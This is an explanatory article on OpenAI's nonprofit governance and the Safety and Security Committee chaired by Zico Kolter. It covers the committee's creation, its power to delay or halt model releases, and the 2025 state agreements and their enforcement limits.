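# Zico Kolter and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

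## Why does OpenAI have a nonprofit board with a safety committee?

OpenAI develops the GPT series of AI models and the chatbot ChatGPT. A charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board of directors oversees safety across the organisation and can stop the release of a model. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

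Few technology companies have a nonprofit board with a safety committee overseeing them. OpenAI does because it began as a charity, and when it later needed far more money than donors would give, it took in investors without giving them control.

### A charity that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) recalled that in those years it expected progress to come more from top researchers' ideas than from supercomputers. The lab had no products or revenue. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google each gave at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts.

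OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

By 2019 the early bet on ideas over hardware looked wrong. The most impressive systems used the most computing power, and OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In response, it announced a for-profit arm that March, a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

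The cap was generous, but the rules on control were stricter. The nonprofit's board governed the new company, and every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Investors accepted these terms. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft invested $1 billion later the same year.

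### What the directors owe, and to whom

A board of directors has final legal responsibility for an organisation. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves most of the management to staff. A board committee is usually a few directors who follow one subject closely. In business, common subjects are audit and executive pay. Charities also often create committees to focus on particular tasks, according to Runquist's *Duties and Liabilities of Directors of Nonprofits* (2014). California's statute for charities, quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*, allows such delegation as long as the board keeps ultimate direction. A board can normally take back powers it has delegated, which is partly why it matters that the safety committee's powers later went into agreements with two state governments.

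Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which legally oblige them to act for the organisation's benefit and not their own. Lorman (2018) lists three such duties for charities. The duty of care requires directors to give the job the attention that a sensible person would give it in the same position. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they reasonably believe to be the organisation's best interests. The duty of obedience, which matters most at OpenAI, requires them to stay within the charity's purposes and make sure that it pursues its mission.

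In an ordinary company, directors' duty of loyalty usually means making money for shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders. Under its Charter, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring plans, pointed out that the for-profit arm's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A director could therefore vote in good conscience for a step that left investors with nothing, if it served the mission.

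At least one OpenAI executive seems to have understood the duty differently. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon reportedly told director Helen Toner in 2023 that she had violated her duties by voting to dismiss Altman. If he meant duties to investors, he was wrong. The charge was not absurd, though, because a director who badly damages a charity's main asset for no good reason may well fail its mission too. OpenAI itself conceded that directors had no duty to investors in December 2024, when it complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

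Shareholders can sue a company's directors to enforce their duties, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large, loosely defined group with no practical way to sue. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, therefore acts on their behalf. OpenAI is an extreme case because the beneficiaries the attorney general represents are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has a say because OpenAI is headquartered there.

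### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said this was because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. Brockman lost his position as board chair the same day. Four directors remained: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

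The announcement described no incident. Toner later testified that there was no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she said the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed under oath that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

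The decision lasted less than a week. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for two days. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, then replaced her. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury …* that employees pushed back and Microsoft intervened.

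Some of the people who asked for Altman's return had little faith in him. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who signed the staff letter, testified in 2026 that she feared OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft if he didn't return, and she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety (Business Insider, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*). Sutskever said he also signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

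Gordon (2023) reported on 22 November, in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, that Altman was back and a new board was forming. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside investigation found that the directors had not needed to fire him, according to WebJosh's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI’s board of directors*.

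Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal authority to fire Sam Altman. They had to reinstate him because the employees and the largest investor could leave, or threaten to, and the board's one-sentence explanation gave both groups little reason to support it. Any committee that wants to stop a major release at OpenAI has to consider how the same employees and investor would respond.

### Testimony about safety reviews

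More of the reasons behind the word "candid" came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in federal court in Oakland. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was running a competing AI business by the time of the trial, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity they had founded together. Some of the testimony concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors.

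*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account of Murati's recorded video testimony. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No." She had checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she had made sure the model went through the review.

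McCauley gave a similar account in her deposition, where, according to Business Insider, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no internal safety review before its launch in India. The detail about India may belong to a different episode, since TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists a deployment of GPT-4 there, not GPT-4 Turbo, among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Musk's lawyers separately raised complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety process was complete.

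Murati is a better witness than McCauley on the central point because she described her own conversation and a check she made herself. She also did not take the old board's side. She criticised its decision to fire Altman, said it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and described her complaints about him as "completely management related". However, she now runs a rival company, and McCauley lost her board seat when Altman returned. The two women may well have been describing the same event, in which case McCauley's account adds little independent support. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misdescribed a safety requirement and that a colleague caught it, but it does not show that this model was released without review, since by her account the review took place.

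On the stand, Altman disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put Murati's and McCauley's statements to him in cross-examination, and that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's approach. Altman's reported denial was broad and did not address what the legal department had or had not said about the model.

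According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

Whichever version is right, the dispute points to a weakness of any part-time board, which is that directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert on nonprofits, said "it's a big problem" if a chief executive keeps safety information from the board. A safety committee made up of directors also relies on executives for its information.

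### The structure since October 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the 2019 arrangement. It argued that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the amount of money it now needed. Under its plan, a new company would run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October that year.

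| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | OpenAI, Inc. | The same legal body, now named the OpenAI Foundation |
| For-profit | OpenAI LP at first, a capped-profit company | OpenAI Group PBC |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares without a cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | All profit above the caps | 26% of the shares, and a warrant for more |
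| Source of the nonprofit's control | Its board governed the for-profit directly | It appoints and can remove every director of the company |

OpenAI Group PBC (the company) is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the other 47%. The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit controls the company through special rights, which only it holds, to choose the company's directors and replace them at any time. Its shareholding does not give it control, because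 a 26% holder can lose any ordinary shareholder vote.

In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted when the deal closed. Taylor chairs the nonprofit's board, and Altman sits on it. At the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also took seats on the company's board. The nonprofit's directors can remove the company's board, but most of them would be removing themselves.

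Kolter was the exception. He sits only on the nonprofit's board and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The agreements with the two states called for a second director to move to the same position within a year. The Safety and Security Committee also belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, but it oversees both. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he described the committee's job as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI".

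## How did Kolter come to join the board and chair the committee?

Kolter joined OpenAI's board on 8 August 2024 and became chair of the Safety and Security Committee on 16 September. The board had created the committee in May to give advice, with Altman as a member. In September Altman left the committee, and the remaining directors gained the authority to delay a release.

### The first committee

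The committee began at the end of May 2024, a bad month for safety work at OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned that month. They had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Leike wrote on X that the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months (SiliconANGLE, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team after the two men left. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, then announced that she was leaving too, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024). OpenAI was also criticised that month, according to TIME, for exit agreements under which former employees who criticised the company could lose equity they had already earned. It later said it had never enforced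 those terms and would remove them.

On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced a committee to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee. The other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The remaining members were five senior employees: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; John Schulman, head of alignment science; Lilian Weng, head of safety systems; Matt Knight, head of security; and Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness.

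Paul Nakasone, a retired army general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June when he became a director. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

The committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and further developing OpenAI's safety processes. It would then make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted. The announcement did not give the committee the power to stop or delay a model. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it expected to be more capable than its existing ones.

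Press coverage focused on the committee's membership. SiliconANGLE described the panel as made up entirely of insiders and reported observers' worry that it might provide little or no independent oversight. IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) made a similar point. SiliconANGLE's description is fair only if outside directors count as insiders, since Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman did not work for OpenAI. But six of the original nine members did, and several of them ran the departments whose processes the committee was about to review. People who run a process usually know its faults, so this membership was reasonable for writing an internal review but poorly suited to checking on management.

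Accounts differ on how large Altman's role was. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead the new group. OpenAI's announcement listed him among the directors leading it but named Taylor as chair. In either case, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a member of the committee while it reviewed how the company decided what was safe to release.

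### A machine learning professor

Kolter began studying AI as a first-year student at Georgetown University in the early 2000s, when machine learning was "an esoteric, niche area", as he told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. He finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010, spent two years at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher, and has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 2012. He has also held industry posts throughout his career, and when he joined the board he was advising Bosch and the AI security start-up Gray Swan.

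Kolter also became the sixth head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department on 15 June 2024, succeeding Roni Rosenfeld. The university describes the department, founded in 2006, as the first of its kind in the world. In the university's announcement, Kolter said that research in most sciences takes 10 or 20 years to reach practical use, while advances in machine learning were reaching products within months. He wanted the department to assess the risks of AI as well as develop its methods.

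Much of his research concerns robustness, or how reliably a system behaves when its inputs are unusual or someone has altered them to fool it. He also studies AI safety more broadly, how training data affects models, and new neural network designs, including ones with hard constraints built into their layers. In 2023 he was part of a team that found an automated way to bypass the safeguards of chatbots, including ChatGPT.

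Kolter already knew people at OpenAI. O'Brien reports that he was close enough to the founders to attend the launch party at an AI conference in 2015. Noam Brown, an OpenAI research scientist who had studied at Carnegie Mellon, regarded him as a former mentor. These ties suggest that the board chose someone OpenAI's staff already knew and liked, but they are weak evidence of partiality, since machine learning was a small field in 2015 and it would have been hard to find a senior researcher who knew nobody at OpenAI.

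### The appointment in August

OpenAI (2024) explained the choice of Kolter almost entirely by his expertise. It said his work on safety, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and robustness would make him "an invaluable technical director for our governance". Taylor said Kolter would add "deep technical understanding and perspective in AI safety and robustness". OpenAI immediately made him an ordinary member of the committee, which Taylor continued to chair.

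The board needed expertise in AI research. Sutskever had provided it until November 2023, and the directors who joined after Altman's dismissal came mostly from business, law and government. Kolter was the only AI researcher on the board, according to a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette report carried by The Bradford Era.

The timing was awkward for OpenAI because Schulman resigned the same week to join its rival Anthropic. Brockman, the company's president, began a sabbatical, and Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the 11 original founders remained. Schulman was one of the five employees on the committee and the one responsible for alignment research, so the committee gained one alignment specialist and lost another within days. Unlike Schulman, an employee who ultimately answered to Altman, Kolter sat on the board that oversaw Altman.

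When Kolter joined, the job was still to advise, and he sounded more like a new colleague than an inspector. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* quotes him as looking forward to helping to "guide the amazing work being done at OpenAI".

### Five recommendations

Kolter joined with less than three weeks left in the 90-day review, which was due to end on 26 August, so most of the work must have been done before he arrived. On 16 September OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which grouped the committee's recommendations under five headings. OpenAI said it was adopting them, though what that meant in practice varied a good deal.

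| Recommendation | What OpenAI had done or decided | What it said it would explore |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governance for safety and security | A committee of directors under Kolter, with authority to delay releases | Nothing further |
| Stronger security | Tighter internal limits on access to information, and more staff for round-the-clock security operations | A centre where AI companies could share information about threats |
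| Openness about safety work | Continued publication of system cards, the reports on a model's capabilities and risks | More ways to share and explain the work |
| Work with outside organisations | Research agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and new collaborations on independent safety assessments | More opportunities for independent testing |
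| A single safety framework for developing and monitoring models | Reorganised research, safety and policy teams, and a plan for launch criteria that the committee would approve | Nothing further |

On openness and outside collaboration, OpenAI mostly described things it was already doing. It had published system cards for years and had already signed the agreements with the two government institutes. Its promise to "look for more ways" to explain safety work is hard to break because there is no clear measure of how many would be enough. The security commitments were more concrete but included no figures or dates.

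Before September, the committee could suggest improvements to the rules for releasing a model. The recommendations on governance and on the single framework gave it more authority. OpenAI said it would build an integrated framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would have to approve. The committee could also intervene in a particular launch.

Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments and on what happened after release, and would meet representatives of the safety and security teams. If it was not satisfied, it could delay the release "until safety concerns are addressed". The board formalized the committee's authority in a written consent the same month.

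OpenAI's September post gave oversight of launches to the committee "along with the full board", which could mean that either body could delay a model or that they had to act together. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments the following February, OpenAI (2025) said more simply that the committee itself "has the authority to delay a release". OpenAI did not explain in either document who would decide that a concern had been resolved. If the committee decides, it can delay a release indefinitely, which amounts to a veto, but if management decides, the committee can do little more than ask management to reconsider.

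OpenAI reported that, in an early use of the new arrangement, the committee had looked at the safety evaluation results for o1, the company's first "reasoning" model, and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. In its post, OpenAI did not mention any changes the committee had asked for.

### Who left and who stayed

The September post listed the new committee's members without Altman and did not discuss his departure. Taylor and the technical staff were also off the committee, TIME reported. That left four directors: Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

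Altman probably left the committee because of a conflict of interest, which is also how Morris (2024) interpreted his exit in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. A chief executive is responsible for getting products out, so he can hardly be a convincing member of a group meant to hold them back when necessary. The conflict had existed since May, but it mattered more once the committee could delay launches rather than only make recommendations, because Altman would then have been voting on whether to overrule himself.

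Taylor's departure from the committee is harder to explain. He was not an employee, and the board he chaired kept its own oversight of launches. His departure did give the committee and the full board different chairs, so if the two disagreed, each side would at least have someone senior.

With the change, the committee lost the employees who knew most about how OpenAI tested its models. D'Angelo had experience in running a technology company, Nakasone in cybersecurity and Seligman in law, but Kolter was now the only AI researcher in the group. The other three would have to rely heavily on him when OpenAI's staff presented a technical case for release. His appointment in August made the September change much easier, because without him a committee of outside directors would have had no specialist to read the evaluations. It is unknown whether the board already had this in mind when it recruited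 him.

### How people received the change

Few people questioned Kolter's qualifications. Brown called him "a world expert in machine learning" and said his students loved him, though Brown was a friend and an OpenAI employee. Nathan Calvin's praise is stronger evidence, because he is general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has been among OpenAI's sharpest critics, and OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home during its legal fight with Musk. Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter "seems like a good choice to be running this". Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

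The doubts were about the board that had chosen Kolter. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that the "independent" committee consisted of existing OpenAI directors. The directors responsible for the company's success had chosen members of their own board to oversee its safety.

This complaint is weak on its own, because an outsider with no seat on the board would have had less authority over Altman. It is stronger given that, in September 2024, the board could have responded to a serious disagreement by replacing Kolter as chair or taking back the power to delay releases, without asking anyone outside OpenAI. The committee was independent of management but not of the board, where Altman still had a seat.

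Toner and McCauley, the two former directors, had a broader objection. They had argued in *The Economist* in May that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies directly. They had some standing to say so, having seen how little they could do with their formal powers in November 2023. Commercial pressure had also grown since then. When the new committee took over, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of $150 billion, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024).

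Kolter had made a similar point himself. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he told the Post-Gazette in 2023, after his team's work on chatbot safeguards. He could still hold that view after joining the board, because an outside director can do useful work alongside regulators and independent testers. In May 2026 he was a defence witness in Musk's lawsuit and, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, testified: "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He had seen far more of OpenAI's safety work than most of its critics had, but his role on the board also meant he was vouching for a process he had helped oversee for almost two years.

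## What authority do the 2025 agreements give the committee and its chair?

The October 2025 agreements let the committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that has passed the company's safety tests. They also let Kolter, as chair, attend the company's board meetings and read its papers, though he has no vote there. The committee already had most of this authority. The main change is that the nonprofit has now promised two states that the committee will keep it, so the board can no longer quietly take it back.

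The promises are in two documents. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, on condition that OpenAI accepted similar terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) lists 20 concessions and cites the matching paragraphs of each document. The terms on the committee appear to be the same in substance in both documents.

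The company is not a party to California's memorandum. The nonprofit made the promises, and it relies on the company's charter and separate contracts to bind the company. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, which suggests that the nonprofit had few staff of its own.

### The clauses on safety

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose. For safety and security decisions, however, Paragraph 8 says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role. Investors would therefore have little ground to sue a director for holding back a profitable model because it was dangerous.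 Voting to release that model because a competitor was taking customers would break the rule.

Under the 2019 structure, the mission came before profit in every decision, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and gives it authority from two sources. The older is a "unanimous written consent" of 15 September 2024, a resolution that all directors must approve but that doesn't require a meeting. It lets the committee oversee and review safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. Altman was on the board by then, so he must have agreed to the resolution.

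The committee's newer source of authority is a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which must give the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Before October 2025, the nonprofit managed the for-profit arm directly, so a committee of its board could give instructions. The company now has its own board, and another organisation's committee has authority over it only through a contract or a clause in its charter.

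Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company. As chair, Kolter has full observation rights, which means he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

These rights depend on what executives tell the company's directors. If executives don't tell the directors about a failed test, paragraph 10 does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. He would have to find out through the committee's own reviews or its contacts with staff. Schizer's warning at the Musk trial about chief executives who keep safety information from the board also applies to an observer.

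Kolter also has no personal veto. The committee holds the power to halt a release, and the memorandum has no rule on how its members vote. At the time of the restructuring, the committee consisted of Kolter and three members of the company's board, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

Paragraph 11 gives the committee its strongest power, which is to require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs. The clause is valuable because thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated. The committee can object to a danger they don't cover, or to tests it considers too weak.

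The paragraph mentions halting releases but not training runs or internal tests. Paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of development, and the approval right may be broad enough to stop such work, but the memorandum is unclear on this.

### Staff, reports and meetings

Several other terms are supposed to help the committee do its job or help the attorneys general check on it.

| Subject | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Commitment |
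|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and resources | 13 | 11 | The company provides what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge |
| A second separate director | 14 | 12 | Within a year, one more director besides the chair serves only on the nonprofit's board |
| Public reports | 17 | 15 | The company reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |
| Meetings | 18 | 16 | Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
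| Notice | 19 | 17 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a change of control |

The nonprofit's right under paragraph 13 covers access to the company's employees, models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole. The committee has no guaranteed budget or staff, and if it wanted analysts, it might have to persuade the rest of the board to ask for them.

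The reporting terms are weaker. The company writes the annual report, and the memorandum does not require the report to cover the committee's decisions. The regular meetings with California's attorney general do not have to include anyone from the Safety and Security Committee, though the attorney general could ask to speak to Kolter.

### What was new

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm the authority his committee already had, and the memorandum's wording supports him. Paragraph 11 states that the committee "has and will continue to have" its power over releases, and paragraph 9 ties the approval right to "current practice" before the restructuring.

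In September 2024, OpenAI left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the full board. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum does not mention the full board, and it allows the committee to halt a release rather than only delay it, even if the model passes its thresholds. Kolter described the power more mildly, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", whereas under paragraph 11 it can require them.

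The committee also matters more than it did, because the nonprofit lost power elsewhere. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the nonprofit had management-level control of the whole business until 2025. It now has direct control over safety and security decisions and chooses the company's directors, but it does not otherwise run the company. In 2024 the nonprofit's board could intervene in a launch through the committee or by giving the order itself. Now the committee's contract is its main way to intervene.

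### Choosing the company's directors

The nonprofit's remaining general power comes from its Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. These shares are separate from its 26% stake. Under paragraph 7, the company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself, to change the charter article that contains the mission, or to create most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors. According to Not For Private Gain's citations, the same article contains the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, so the company cannot delete that rule without the nonprofit's approval.

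The nonprofit can replace the company's directors "at any time", as OpenAI says, but other shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. Investors could therefore use this power to punish a particular director, but they would struggle to take over the board.

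A bigger limitation is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Whether Class N shares protect the mission depends on who is on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the shares would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

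### How the nonprofit could weaken the committee

The nonprofit's board can also change the committee. The memorandum sets no minimum number of members or terms of office, and it does not require any member to understand AI. It names Kolter as chair "when the Recapitalization is consummated", and the Delaware Department of Justice wrote that he would "initially" hold the post. Neither phrase prevents the board from replacing him later.

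Kolter has some accidental protection against being replaced as chair. The chair cannot sit on the company's board, and when the restructuring closed he was the only director who qualified. To replace him, the board would have needed to recruit someone or take one of its members off the company's board. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and may now be a second candidate.

The nonprofit must give California advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. The 21-day period in paragraph 19 does not apply to this notice, so a day's warning might be enough. The clause also doesn't mention changes in membership. If the board replaced two sceptical members with more agreeable ones, it could argue that the committee's authority had not changed and that no notice was required. Delaware's summary refers more loosely to "significant changes in corporate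 governance", which might cover a new chair.

Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would be harder. Under paragraph 11 the committee "will continue to have" that power, so California could treat removing it as a breach even if the nonprofit gave notice. The nonprofit would probably answer that the same paragraph allows for material changes, since it requires notice of them. A court would have to decide. A board that wanted a weaker committee would probably start by changing its membership, which avoids this dispute.

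### What counts as safety and security

The committee's approval right and the ban on considering profit both apply to "safety and security", so their scope depends on what that phrase covers. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the company's charter does not define the phrase. Both writers belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations.

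Kolter reads the phrase broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien. His examples included the theft of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a system behaves), AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text online, AI help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

Paragraph 8 supports a broad reading, because it counts "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members as safety and security matters. Taken literally, this wording makes any subject a safety matter once the committee acts on it. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025, the host Rob Wiblin said that if the members can define safety for themselves, there is "almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on releases.

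That probably goes too far. The approval right in paragraph 9 applies to company actions "relating to safety and security as described above", consistent with earlier practice. If the committee had only ever reviewed major launches, the company could argue that the committee had no right to approve anything else. A military contract would be a good test, because it could change how people use a model without a new release. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

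OpenAI has not published the two documents that would resolve much of this, the September 2024 written consent and the approval contract. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it was still in force. The contract might prohibit each major release until the committee approves it, or it might allow releases unless the committee objects in time. The second arrangement would be weaker, because executives could get a release through by supplying information late. It is also unclear who decides whether an action concerns safety, whether the company can appeal, and what happens if OpenAI goes ahead without approval.

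Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a contract about security could reveal something useful to attackers, but a description of the committee's voting rules seems less likely to. The nonprofit must promptly give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, and the public has to rely on that office to read them.

### Who can go to court

Either party to California's memorandum can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum lists no fines, so the attorney general would probably enforce it by asking a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The nonprofit cannot cancel the memorandum by itself, because paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent. However, the attorney general is elected, and a future one who disliked the terms could agree to end them.

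Delaware's Jennings told the *Financial Times* that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public", as Not For Private Gain notes. Her office and Bonta's can also enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors under charity law, so in principle either could sue if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A judge might be reluctant to overrule the committee's technical judgment, so the case would be much easier to win with evidence that committee members had considered profit.

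Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum. The nonprofit could enforce the approval contract against the company, but most of its directors would then be suing a company whose board they also sit on. Shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company could bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf against its own directors, for neglecting safety in favour of profit. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and helped write Not For Private Gain's statement, discussed this option with 80,000 Hours. A 2% stake was worth about $10 billion at the restructuring, and few shareholders with that much of the company will sue its directors for putting profit first.

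The attorneys general are therefore the most likely enforcers, and there is some evidence that California's is paying attention. Aguilar and Bracy write that Bonta's office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request, but they do not describe the investigation's subject.

### A stock market listing

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers on 8 June 2026 but had not decided when to go public.

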